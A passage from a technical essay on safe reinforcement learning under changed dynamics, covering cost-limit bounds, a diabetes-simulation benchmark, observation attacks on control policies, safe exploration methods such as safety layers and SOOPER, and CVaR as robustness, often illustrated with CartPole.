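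Narrowing the band to a quarter of a metre still leaves almost enough room for the standard pole at 12 degrees. But for the long pole, it lowers the largest lean that the cart can correct from rest, with the standard push, from about 0.10 to 0.06 radians.

Once the training cost is zero, the designer can lower the limit only by making it negative. He and colleagues tried this, although no policy can meet a negative limit because cost is never negative. With a limit of −1, CPO reached zero violations but lost a great deal of reward, while PPO-Lagrangian behaved as it had with a limit of zero. He and colleagues also tried adding a cost for every step the agent took towards the nearest hazard. This brought PPO-Lagrangian close to zero violations with a satisfactory reward, but it lowered CPO's reward. Such a cost creates a margin measured in distance. In the CartPole example, it would teach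 the cart to keep well away from the half-metre mark, which is the wrong habit for a long pole.

### How far the cost can move

A designer who wants to choose a margin needs to know how much a given change in the dynamics could add to the cost. Theory offers an answer, which Tangri and Calliess use in their result about slack. It relies on the total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Here the two distributions are those of the next state under the old and the new dynamics, and $\varepsilon$ is the distance between them, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in training. If both environments start in the same way and no step costs more than $C_{\max}$, then

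$$\big|J_c^{\text{new}} - J_c^{\text{train}}\big| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,C_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor for each step.

The denominator is squared because two factors each contribute a $1-\gamma$. If we run the policy in both environments at once, with the random events matched as closely as possible, the two runs separate at each step with a probability of about $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, one run then incurs the maximum cost for ever and the other incurs none, a difference of $C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Adding up the discounted chances of separating at each step gives the other factor, $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

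With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $C_{\max} = 1$, the bound is 9.9. The largest possible discounted cost is 100, so 9.9 is a lot for a change that affects about one step in a thousand. To guarantee a cost of at most 10 after the change, the designer would have to train with a limit of 0.1.

The bound is so large because it treats every separation as the worst case. Tangri and Calliess also give an exact expression, in which each step contributes only the amount by which the new dynamics change the expected future cost. A change that moves the agent from one safe state to an equally safe one therefore adds nothing. But computing this expression requires knowing the future cost under the new dynamics, which is what the designer is trying to find out.

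The bound is useless for deterministic systems. In CartPole, a push from a given state leads to exactly one next state, and making the pole a millimetre longer changes that next state slightly. The two next-state distributions then don't overlap, so the total-variation distance between them is 1, its maximum. The bound becomes 9,900, although the cost cannot exceed 100, and it is the same for a pole five times as long.

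This happens because total-variation distance measures whether the next states coincide and ignores how close they are. A measure based on closeness would distinguish between the two poles, but it would give a useful bound only if the future cost changed gradually from one state to the next. Near the point where a pole becomes unrecoverable, the cost changes abruptly, because a tiny difference in state determines whether the pole falls.

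Tangri and Calliess test each new policy statistically before deployment, using data that an existing safe policy has collected in the real environment, rather than relying on the bound for safety. If the simulator is inaccurate, the test needs more data, but the guarantee is not weakened. They assume that the real dynamics stay fixed, so the guarantee still covers only one set of dynamics, though it is the set in which the policy will act.

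### Eight algorithms and unfamiliar patients

The theory gives little indication of how large the problem is, so we have to measure it experimentally. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ran a large experiment on simulated people with diabetes. Every five simulated minutes, the agent can recommend insulin or a meal. It observes a glucose reading and its trend, the insulin still active from earlier doses, and the times of meals, but not how sensitive the patient is to insulin. Like the length of the pole in CartPole, this hidden quantity determines how strongly each action works.

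The simulator covers three conditions (Type 1 diabetes, Type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump, and Type 2 diabetes without one) in children, adolescents and adults. In each of these nine groups, Kwon and colleagues trained a policy on patient 1 and tested it on patients 2 to 10. They did this for eight constrained algorithms, with three training runs each and a cost limit of 100 per simulated day.

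They scored the results with two clinical measures. Time in range is the percentage of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. The risk index is higher when glucose is dangerously low or high. Their standard for safety was a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Change (points) | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
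|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

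Seven of the eight algorithms met both standards on the patient they had trained on and missed both on the unseen patients. The eighth, PCPO, did badly on all the patients, which Kwon and colleagues attribute to a failure of training. Five of the seven adjust a penalty weight. The other two, CPO and CRPO, enforce the limit in other ways, but their time in range fell by about as much, so the weakness doesn't seem to be specific to the penalty update. All seven are trained to satisfy a constraint on one patient, and nothing in that training requires them to satisfy it on others.

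Episode length should not account for the difference between the columns. Training episodes lasted one simulated day and test episodes lasted seven, but Kwon and colleagues also ran the evaluation on the training patients over seven days. The longer episodes could still have made the effect of the unfamiliar patients larger, if small errors build up over a week.

Some of the ten-point drop may have occurred because patient 1 is easier to treat than the other nine, rather than because the policy failed to generalise. The experiment by Kwon and colleagues does not rule this out, because they trained only on patient 1 in each group. It is therefore unclear how well a policy trained on patient 5, for example, would have treated that patient. Mankowitz and colleagues also trained an ordinary agent on their long poles, which ruled out the possibility that long poles were just harder to control.

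The clinical measures also differ from the cost that the algorithms had to limit. The results show that patients were less safe, which matters more in practice, but not how far each policy exceeded its cost limit of 100.

The size of the gap is again a poor guide to which policy to deploy. CUP had the second-largest drop but still had the best time in range on unseen patients. TRPO-Lagrangian had the smallest drop of the seven and one of the lowest scores. The algorithms that did best on patient 1 had more room to drop. However, the differences on unseen patients are small, and with three runs per algorithm they could be due to chance.

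The benchmark is strong evidence that policies trained to be safe can stop being safe. It doesn't show whether caution made things worse, because all eight algorithms were constrained. An agent trained on the reward alone might also have lost ten points, or twenty. Including such an agent would have been especially informative here, because the reward already favours actions that lower the predicted clinical risk over the next two hours. The reward alone would have encouraged some caution, so the comparison would have isolated the effect of the constraint.

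### Disturbed observations are a different problem

Researchers sometimes cite the experiments of Liu and colleagues as further evidence that safe policies are fragile. The experiments do show fragility, but to altered observations rather than altered dynamics. Liu and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian agents on six tasks in which a simulated car, drone or four-legged robot runs between two boundaries or in a circle. An adversary then changed each agent's observations within a small range, without changing the true state.

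Under attack, the average cost per episode on the task in which the car runs between boundaries rose from 0.16 to 184, and the reward rose from 561 to 625. An adversary that tried only to increase the reward raised the cost as much as one that tried to increase the cost. One would expect this of a policy at the edge of what is safe in a tempting problem, where the nearby behaviour that earns more reward is also unsafe. Such a policy can have a cost of nearly zero before the attack, because the car incurs a cost only when it crosses a boundary or exceeds a speed threshold. It can drive just below the threshold at no cost and with hardly any margin.

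The result also means that monitoring a system's reward may not reveal a collapse in safety, because the reward can hold steady or improve at the same time. A standard type of attack, designed to disturb the agent's actions as much as possible, lowered the reward but often did not raise the cost, because an agent that performs badly may not get near the danger.

Liu and colleagues then trained agents against their own adversaries. On the same car task, the cost under attack stayed below 0.05, and the reward without an attack was about 10% lower than before. As with the stricter limit in the speed example, the agent gave up some reward for a safety margin.

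A disturbed observation misleads the agent about its state, but each action still does what it did in training. When the dynamics change, the agent may observe its state perfectly and still be wrong about what its action will do, so the two problems call for different defences. Liu and colleagues proved a bound on the cost under disturbed observations that depends on how sharply the policy's actions change with the observation. A smoother policy has a lower bound, and for a policy that ignores its observations, the bound equals the original cost limit.

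This kind of smoothness does not protect against a change in dynamics. The agent in the speed example drives at 0.5 whatever it observes, so a false observation cannot push it over the limit, but a rise in $k$ from 1 to 1.2 does.

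## What a cautious learner never experiences

Whereas a penalty or cost limit changes how training scores an agent's experience, methods for safe exploration mostly change the experience itself. These methods keep the agent out of states that might be harmful, or stop it from taking risky actions, so its training data covers fewer states and actions. In states outside that data, the trained network has to extrapolate from the ones someone considered safe.

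### Ending the episode at the first failure

The crudest method is to end the episode at failure, as standard CartPole does when the pole tilts past 12 degrees. The agent therefore never learns what a push does at 13 degrees. This method requires no knowledge of the dynamics, but it can't guarantee safety because the episode stops only after the failure has happened. It prevents further damage, but it also prevents the agent from experiencing recovery after a failure.

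In CartPole itself the loss is small, because a test with a longer pole also ends at 12 degrees. The gap is more serious with the supervisor imagined earlier, who catches the pole at six degrees during training. Nobody catches it at deployment, so a knock that tilts it to eight degrees puts the agent in a state where it has never acted. A good controller would easily recover a standard pole from there. The agent might too, if its network extrapolates correctly, but it has had no practice at this, even with the same pole it trained on.

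### Correcting the action

A safety layer lets the episode continue and corrects the agent's actions. In the version that Dalal and colleagues published in 2018, the layer makes the smallest change that keeps the next state within a limit. Let $c(s)$ be the quantity to keep below a ceiling $C$, and let $g(s)$ be an estimate of how much one unit of action adds to it. If the action is a single number and the policy proposes $\pi(s)$, the environment receives

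$$a = \pi(s) - \max\left(0,\; \frac{c(s) + g(s)\,\pi(s) - C}{g(s)^2}\right) g(s)$$

When the layer predicts a value below the ceiling, the maximum is zero and the action passes through unchanged. Otherwise the correction brings the prediction down to exactly $C$.

A hypothetical CartPole agent can choose any force, but a layer limits how fast the pole may swing to the right. With the standard pole, each newton to the right slows that swing by about 0.027 radians per second at each step. If the agent's chosen force would leave the swing 0.1 radians per second too fast, the layer adds 3.7 newtons to the right. With a pole five times as long, the same 3.7 newtons slow the swing by only 0.02 radians per second, a fifth of the excess.

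The layer's protection therefore depends on $g$ being accurate for the pole in use and on a one-step check being enough. A cart moving fast towards the end of the track can pass that check until it is too late to brake.

The agent never sees what the rejected actions would have done, so if the layer is too strict, the data will not show it. Overly strict layers seem to be common. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, observe that the hand-designed constraints in such filters are usually too restrictive, which leaves the agent with an unreasonably small region and an overly conservative policy.

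### Expanding a certified region

Other methods start with a small region where the agent is safe and expand it using data collected inside it. In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues did this with a statistical model of the dynamics and a Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure that must keep falling for the system to settle. Yang and colleagues asked how far such a region can expand.

For each state and action, their model gives a set of possible next states, which must always include the true one. They call a collection of state-action pairs a feasible zone if every state in it satisfies the safety constraint and every possible next state has at least one action in the zone. An agent that keeps to the zone can continue forever without a violation, whichever of the possible next states occurs.

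Exploration then alternates between the zone and the model. The algorithm computes the largest feasible zone that the current model allows, and the agent tries everything in it. Inside the zone, each set of possible next states shrinks to the single one that the agent observed. To enlarge the zone, the algorithm must also learn something about actions outside it, where the agent may not go. Yang and colleagues prove that this is possible only if the dynamics have some form of continuity. They assume that the true dynamics $f$ satisfy

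$$d\big(f(x_1,u_1),\, f(x_2,u_2)\big) \;\le\; L\; d\big((x_1,u_1),\,(x_2,u_2)\big)$$

where $x$ is a state, $u$ an action, $d$ a distance, and $L$ a number called the Lipschitz constant. With $L = 1.73$, an untried state-action pair at a distance of 0.1 from a tried one must lead to a state within 0.173 of the observed result. The algorithm removes all other possibilities. Smaller sets allow a larger zone, which yields more data, and the process stops when neither the zone nor the model changes any more.

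Yang and colleagues tested this on three small simulated systems and found no constraint violations. One system was a double integrator, a point that speeds up or slows down along a line, and another was a unicycle that has to steer around an obstacle.

| System | Prior knowledge | Rounds | Share of the truly safe zone reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | $L$ = 1.73, the true value | 8 | 100% |
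| Double integrator | $L$ estimated at 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| Double integrator | $L$ estimated at 2.00 | 2 | 1% |
| Double integrator | True $L$, smaller area of exact knowledge at the start | 2 | 0.4% |
| Pendulum | Default | 14 | 52% |
| Pendulum | Larger initial sets of possible next states | 6 | 10% |
| Unicycle | Default | 10 | 96% |

On the double integrator, an estimate of $L$ about 16% too high cut the explored share from all to almost none. An estimate that is too low is worse, because the algorithm may then rule out the true next state and lose its guarantee. Yang and colleagues recommend starting with an overestimate and lowering it gradually. On the pendulum, the agent reached only half of the safe zone. They suggest that the rest may be impossible to certify from inside, or that their algorithm, which approximates a step that is too slow to compute exactly, may have stopped early.

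Even an agent that explores the whole safe zone remains ignorant of the situations outside it, which the method protects it from. After exploration of the double integrator had covered the whole zone, the model still included an average of 5.6 wrong next states for each state-action pair outside it.

The guarantee also applies to one fixed system. To build the initial model, Yang and colleagues suggest letting physical quantities such as mass vary over a plausible range, and an engineer could include pole length. But as the agent explores, the algorithm deletes every next state inside the zone that the actual pole does not produce, including those that a longer pole would produce. Thorough exploration with the short pole therefore removes the long pole from the model. An engineer who later changed the pole would have to return to the original, wider model to keep the guarantee.

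Yang and colleagues point out that an inaccurate model can still be safe if it is pessimistic enough. A model that fits the short pole perfectly is not pessimistic enough for the long one. Suppose the constraints are the half-metre band and the 12-degree limit. The safe zone for the short pole then includes the state in which the pole leans motionless at 0.15 radians over a centred cart. By the earlier calculation, the cart cannot save a long pole from that state without leaving the band.

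### Starting from a policy that is already safe

A designer who has a safe but mediocre policy can let the agent explore more freely. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, call such a policy the prior and keep it ready while a second policy explores. At every step their algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost incurred so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come if the explorer takes its next action and the prior takes over afterwards:

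$$\Phi = \sum_{i<t} \gamma^i c_i + \gamma^t\, Q(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $c_i$ is the cost at step $i$, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $Q$ the forecast. The explorer acts if $\Phi$ is below the cost limit, and otherwise the prior acts. With a limit of 10 and a discounted cost so far of 4, the explorer continues if the discounted forecast is 5, but the prior takes over if it is 7. The forecast includes a penalty for epistemic uncertainty, which SOOPER estimates from the disagreement among several neural networks, so $\Phi$ reaches the limit sooner in unfamiliar states.

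SOOPER trains the explorer in a learned model of the environment and ends a simulated episode whenever the prior would have to take over. A bonus for uncertain states counters the narrowing of coverage by sending the explorer towards the states the model predicts least well, as far as the budget permits. As the model improves, its forecasts become less pessimistic and the prior takes over less often.

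Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER meets the cost limit in every episode. The proof assumes Gaussian noise and smooth dynamics, with known bounds on how fast the dynamics vary and how complex they are. It also assumes that the true dynamics lie within both the model's error bars and its initial range, and that the prior is safe under every set of dynamics in that initial range.

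Wendl and colleagues trained priors in simulators whose dynamics differed from the target environment's, then let SOOPER continue learning in the target. It stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five simulated tasks, including a harder version of CartPole in which the agent must swing the pole up from below and keep the cart between two lines. On a real remote-controlled race car, SOOPER earned roughly twice the prior's reward without breaking the limit, averaged over five training runs.

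This is good evidence that an agent can explore safely after a modest shift. But the agent kept learning under the new dynamics, which a deployed policy often cannot do, and the prior policies had been trained with varied physics. For the cart and pole, training varied the pole's length by up to 0.1 in either direction, far less than a fivefold change. SOOPER's guarantee for the explorer also depends on someone first producing a prior policy that stays safe under the new dynamics.

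### How much data safety costs

An agent that starts with a safe policy may also not have to give up coverage to stay safe. In *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, Huang and colleagues (2022) studied agents that first explore without any reward and must then plan for any reward they are given. Their agent starts with a baseline policy whose expected cost is below the limit by some margin. They proved that, with high probability, the agent can keep all its exploration within the limit and still need only about as many episodes as the best unconstrained methods, up to a constant factor. It can then use the data to find a nearly optimal policy for any reward and any constraint.

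For example, suppose the limit on expected cost is 25, the baseline policy has an expected cost of 10 per episode, and a reckless explorer has an expected cost of 100. An agent that follows the explorer in one in six episodes, chosen at random, and the baseline in the rest has an expected cost of exactly 25. It collects the same data as the reckless explorer but takes six times as long. If the baseline's expected cost is 24, the agent can follow the explorer in only one episode in 76.

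The agent in this calculation enters dangerous states, but rarely enough for the average to stay within the limit. A designer who cannot tolerate a single violation, as in the setting that Yang and colleagues study, cannot allow even these rare visits. The theorem is therefore an answer to the objection that safe exploration must leave gaps in coverage, but only when "safe" means safe on average.

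The theorem also assumes that the dynamics stay the same between exploration and planning, though the reward and the constraint may change. If someone replaces the pole in CartPole, the data come from the old one, and the baseline policy may no longer be safe. The proof covers environments with a limited number of states and actions, and larger ones whose dynamics have a particular low-rank structure, but it does not apply directly to a neural network trained on CartPole.

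### Dangers that the network forgets

An agent can also lose the benefit of past experience. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton and colleagues (2016) found that deep reinforcement learning agents periodically return to catastrophic states they had learned to avoid, even on simple tasks, including a version of CartPole.

Agents such as DQN can return to dangerous actions because they train on a memory of recent steps. DQN uses a network to estimate the future reward that each action will lead to, and it updates the network on those steps. As the agent improves, it crashes less often, and safe steps gradually replace the crashes in its memory. Training then fits the network to the safe states, and its estimates for the dangerous ones drift. Eventually the estimate for a dangerous action rises high enough that the agent takes it again, and the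 cycle restarts.

Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the fear model, which predicts whether a catastrophe is close. It trains on a separate store of the steps that led up to past catastrophes, so it keeps learning from them after the agent has stopped having them. The agent's learning target then becomes

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state, $F$ the predicted probability of catastrophe and $\lambda$ a weight. The first two terms are the ordinary target for DQN.

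Coverage therefore depends on the experience that training still uses. An agent that crashed often at first and then trained for a long time without crashing may know little more about danger at deployment than one that never crashed. The fear model would help the first agent but not one whose exploration was perfectly safe, because that agent has no catastrophes to store.

### Testing whether wider experience helps

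The methods above leave gaps in an agent's experience, but these gaps do not necessarily harm transfer. A direct test is to train agents that explore more or less widely in the same environment, then change the environment and compare their performance.

*On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) describes an experiment on a five-by-five grid. In training, the agent always starts in the top left corner. It earns 2 points for reaching the top right corner and loses 0.04 points for each step that doesn't reach it. In the test, the agent starts in the bottom left corner. It stores a separate value for each action in each square, so neural network extrapolation can't affect the result.

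One agent used epsilon-greedy exploration, with random actions mixed in. The other always took the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $Q$ is the estimated return, $t$ the total number of steps so far, $N$ the number of times the agent has tried that action in that square, and $c$ a constant. The second term is a bonus for actions that the agent has neglected. Researchers call this rule UCB, for upper confidence bound.

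Jiang and colleagues tested ten settings of each method, with 100 runs per setting and 1,000 episodes per run. Both agents quickly learned the best route from the training start. From the new start, the UCB agent found the best route in nearly every run, but the epsilon-greedy agent did much worse and its results varied widely. Even its best setting, which made nine in ten actions random, fell far short. Every training episode starts in the same corner, and the best route from there runs along the top row, so random steps seldom take the agent deep into the lower rows.

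In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues tested agents under changed dynamics. The agents trained without wind on a seven-by-seven grid, but in the test a gust had a 40% chance of blowing them two squares off course. The UCB agent again did better. This is one of the few direct demonstrations that narrower experience can make an agent cope worse with changed dynamics.

However, the wind changes the dynamics in a way that favours the agent that explored widely. It moves the agent to squares that the training route avoids, but the best way to the goal from each of those squares is essentially the same as before, so an agent that knows the whole board already knows what to do. The same is true of the knock that tilts a standard pole to eight degrees, so the experiment supports the concern about the supervisor who catches the pole at six. But a longer pole changes what each push does, wherever the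 agent is.

Some of the difference between agents also came from how they spread information about the goal to rarely visited squares, rather than from which squares they visited. Two other algorithms, which pass information back along an entire episode at once, did better on the new start than epsilon-greedy Q-learning, though not as well as UCB. They explored in ways as simple as epsilon-greedy's. One of them chose actions at random, favouring those it rated more highly, with a bonus for staying unpredictable.

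The board contains no hazards, and neither agent was cautious, so the experiment is evidence only about coverage. Jiang and colleagues give another example closer to safety, a simplified version of the video game Bigfish in which the agent is a fish that eats smaller fish and dies if it touches a bigger one. In the training level, swimming up happens to avoid the big fish. An agent that has only done this cannot distinguish "swim up" from "avoid the big fish", and in a level where the big fish is above it, following the first rule would kill it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that an agent would come much closer to the right rule if it ran into the big fish from every direction during training, but safe exploration is supposed to prevent this kind of experience.

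### States that training could never reach

During training, the agent could have visited every test state on the five-by-five board, but it could not have encountered the longer pole, because nothing the agent does with a short pole will lengthen it. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction in general terms, calling a state reachable if some policy could encounter it during training and unreachable if none could.

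An agent that has learned to act well in every state it can reach during training will also act well in a test that starts in one of those states. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) noted in *Explore-Go* that if the test starts in an unreachable state, performance can be "arbitrarily bad" however thoroughly the agent has explored. Wide exploration may still help indirectly by reducing coincidental correlations in the training data.

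In their simplest example, an agent has to reach the centre of a cross-shaped board. The four training versions each have their own background colour and starting arm. Along the best routes, the colour perfectly predicts the right direction, so a network can solve all four versions using the colour alone. If the agent also visits the other arms in each version, it sees each colour with every direction, and the colour no longer predicts which way to go. Over 100 runs, ordinary PPO learned the training versions perfectly but did not reliably solve versions with a new, white background. An agent that began each episode with a period of random exploration did much better.

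Weltevrede and colleagues repeated the test in Four Rooms, a grid of four connected rooms in which the doorways, goal and starting position vary. They trained agents on 200 layouts and tested them on 200 unreachable ones, with 20 runs for each method. In one comparison, they added a small share of random steps to DQN's training data. Performance improved slightly on the test layouts and hardly changed on the training layouts, but the network's estimates of future reward became less accurate across the training layouts. DQN calculates the target for each step from its own estimate for the next step, and those estimates are often wrong for states it visits only in passing.

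The paper's own method, also called Explore-Go, avoids this. Each training episode starts with up to 50 steps of pure exploration, which the main agent does not learn from. The main agent then tries to reach the goal from wherever the exploration ended, and learns from that attempt. Because it practises from many unusual positions and follows each attempt through, its estimates for those positions are more accurate.

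Explore-Go did better on the unreachable layouts than two versions of DQN that kept exploring heavily throughout training, one of them with an exploration bonus 50 times the usual size. Both versions visited a larger share of the possible states and actions than Explore-Go did, so wider coverage did not guarantee better transfer. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not fully separate the effect of accurate estimates from the effect of varied starting positions.

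A cautious learner may gain more from practising recoveries from a moderate variety of states than from briefly visiting every dangerous one. A supervisor could arrange this practice by starting the pole at different safe angles.

The evidence is less encouraging for the longer pole. In the cross and in Four Rooms, the agent sees everything that affects the outcome, including the new positions of the doorways. In CartPole, it sees four numbers, none of which is the length of the pole. Wide exploration helped in the cross because it taught the network to ignore the colour, which made no difference to the right action. The pole's length does affect the right action, and an agent that has trained with only one pole gets no information about how.

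### Meeting danger is not enough

If lack of experience with danger were the main reason for unsafe transfer, agents that met danger freely in training should avoid it afterwards. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tested such agents in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*. Each map was a five-by-five grid with one goal and one square of lava. The agent earned one point for reaching the goal and lost one for stepping into the lava, and nothing stopped it from entering the lava during training. In the harder version, the agent saw only nearby squares and had to move to uncover the rest of the map.

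Standard DQN still stepped into lava on unfamiliar maps, even after training on 1,000 different ones. When it failed to reach the goal, it often ended up in the lava instead of wandering harmlessly until time ran out. Each agent had trained for a million episodes and the dynamics were the same on every map, so neither a lack of accidents nor a change in what actions do can explain the failure. The agents had learned about lava in particular arrangements and did not reliably recognise the danger in others.

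Averaging the estimates of nine separately trained networks reduced the accidents considerably. So did adding a classifier that learned from recorded accidents to predict which actions would end in lava, and blocked them at deployment. With more than 100 training maps, the agent with the classifier reached the goal less often than standard DQN, possibly because the classifier blocked too many harmless moves.

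The classifier depends on training accidents even more directly than the policy does. Kenton and colleagues trained it on every state-action pair from training, labelled by whether a catastrophe followed. If exploration were perfectly safe, every label would be the same and the classifier could learn nothing. A designer who plans to rely on learned warnings at deployment therefore has a reason to allow accidents in training, at least in a simulator.

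In CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent jumps over lava to reach a coin, averaging helped much less. Kenton and colleagues trained five PPO agents on each of several sets of 10 to 200 levels. The combined agents did not have significantly fewer accidents on new levels than a single agent. On the small maps, the agent lands in the lava one step after its mistake, but in CoinRun it makes the mistake when it jumps, and it lands in the lava several steps later, unable to change course in the air. With a long pole, failure can also become unavoidable well before the pole reaches 12 degrees.

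Disagreement among the five agents was still useful as a warning. After training on 10 levels, it improved predictions of whether an accident would occur at the next step. It helped less with predictions ten steps ahead, and less when the agents had trained on more levels.

The results show that unrestricted exploration is a poor guarantee of safety even when the dynamics stay the same, so a cautious agent's failure after the dynamics change is not in itself evidence that its caution was to blame. Experience of danger may still be useful. Kenton and colleagues did not train an agent without it, and such an agent might well have hit the lava more often.

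### A complete knowledge of the short pole

An agent could try both pushes in every state that CartPole allows, remember all the results, and know the best push for each state without having seen a single transition of the long pole. Each push has a weaker effect on the long pole, but that is not the only difference.

In some states, the best push for the short pole is wrong for the long one. Take a cart at rest in the centre with a pole that leans 0.05 radians to the right and is swinging back at 0.15 radians per second. In the small-angle equations given earlier, whether the swing will carry the pole past vertical depends on the sign of

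$$\theta + \frac{\theta'}{\omega}$$

where $\omega$ is the falling rate, 3.8 per second for the standard pole and 1.7 for the long one. For the standard pole the sum is 0.011. The swing is too slow, the pole will fall back to the right, and the agent should push right. For the long pole the sum is −0.037. It will swing past vertical and fall to the left, so the agent should push left. The four observed numbers are identical, and full coverage of the short pole gives the agent perfect confidence in the wrong answer.

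A single wrong push does not necessarily lead to failure. Ghosh and colleagues' robust agent coped with a considerable range of pole lengths, but it had trained against altered dynamics. Extra practice with the short pole did not help Mankowitz and colleagues' ordinary agent. That result is suggestive rather than decisive, because extra episodes are not the same as wider exploration.

The equation also shows when experience with the short pole would carry over. With the cart at rest in the centre, the two poles need opposite pushes only if the pole is returning to vertical at a speed (in radians per second) between 1.7 and 3.8 times its lean (in radians). A pole that is motionless at eight degrees, or still falling, needs a push towards the lean whatever its length. An agent that has practised large leans on the short pole would therefore start rescuing the long pole with a push in the right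 direction, while the agent whose supervisor always caught the pole at six degrees might not. Both would probably misjudge when to stop pushing.

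## What risk-averse objectives protect against

Safe exploration narrows what an agent experiences. A risk-averse objective instead lets the agent have bad episodes, but gives them extra weight when training adjusts the policy. Learning to do well in the worst episodes provably helps the agent cope with some changes in dynamics, but the proof does not cover others, such as a longer pole in a pole-balancing task.

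### Weighting the worst episodes

A popular risk-averse objective is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. Suppose a policy has a return of 500 in 90% of its episodes and 50 in the other 10%. Its mean return is 455. With $\alpha = 0.2$, half of the episodes in the worst fifth have a return of 50 and half have a return of 500, so its CVaR is 275.

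A second calculation, the dual form, gives the same number:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}[wR] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le w \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha}, \quad \mathbb{E}[w] = 1$$

Here $R$ is the return, and an imaginary adversary gives each outcome a weight $w$ to make the average return as low as possible. No weight may exceed $1/\alpha$, and the weights must average one so that the altered probabilities still add up to one. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the highest weight is five, so the adversary can raise the chance of failure from 10% to 50%. The chance of success falls to 50%, and the average is again 275. The CVaR of this policy is therefore its ordinary mean in a world where failures are five times as common.

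A second policy always earns 400. Its mean is worse than the first policy's, but its CVaR is better at any $\alpha$ below 0.45. It is therefore the better choice if the adversary could make the first policy's failures more than 2.2 times as common. Choosing $\alpha$ means deciding how large an increase in failures to prepare for.

At $\alpha = 0.1$ the adversary can make failure certain, and the first policy's CVaR drops to 50. Lowering $\alpha$ further has no effect, because the worst recorded outcome is 50 and reweighting the recorded outcomes cannot produce a lower value, such as 40.

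### Which changes in dynamics this covers

The weights in the dual form apply to whole episodes, whereas a change in dynamics acts at each step. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, connected the two. They considered an adversary who multiplies the probability of each transition by some factor $\delta_t$, while keeping the probabilities of all the next states at a sum of one. Along every possible path through an episode of $T$ steps, the factors must satisfy

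$$\delta_1 \cdot \delta_2 \cdots \delta_T \le \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

"Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making: a CVaR Optimization Approach" considers an adversary that can change the dynamics within a fixed budget. It proves that the worst expected cost this adversary can cause equals the CVaR of the cost under the original dynamics. (For costs, CVaR averages the highest values instead of the lowest.) The result holds for any policy in a problem with finitely many states and actions and episodes of fixed length. An agent that minimises CVaR therefore also minimises its worst expected cost over all dynamics within the adversary's budget, even if its designer only meant to protect against bad luck under the original dynamics.

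The adversary's budget covers the whole episode. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the adversary can make one transition five times as likely, or make each of 500 transitions about 0.3% more likely. This is a serious restriction because a real change in dynamics usually lasts the whole episode. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of being hit by a gust of wind at each step in training and a 2% chance where it is deployed. Over 500 steps, the average number of gusts rises from five to ten. Any particular path with ten gusts is about seven times as likely as it was in training. This exceeds the allowed factor of five, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the robot will cope, although it may.

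An older result covers lasting changes better. In *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, Osogami (2012) studied an objective that applies CVaR afresh at every step to the remaining cost. He proved that minimising it is equivalent to minimising the expected cost against an adversary who may multiply each transition probability by up to $1/\alpha$ at every step, regardless of the changes made at other steps. Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ covers the windier site, because it lets the adversary increase transition probabilities by up to a factor of two throughout.

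The drawback is that the adversary can use its full power at every step. If the robot's wheels also slip left or right with equal probability at each step, then at $\alpha = 0.5$ the adversary can make every slip in the episode go the worse way. Chow and colleagues therefore call this kind of objective very conservative.

Osogami also analysed exponential utility, an older risk-averse objective in which large costs count disproportionately. Let $C$ be the total cost, $q_0$ its original distribution and $\rho$ the degree of risk aversion. Then

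$$\frac{1}{\rho}\ln \mathbb{E}_{q_0}\big[e^{\rho C}\big] = \max_{q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{q}[C] - \frac{1}{\rho}\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,q_0)\Big\}$$

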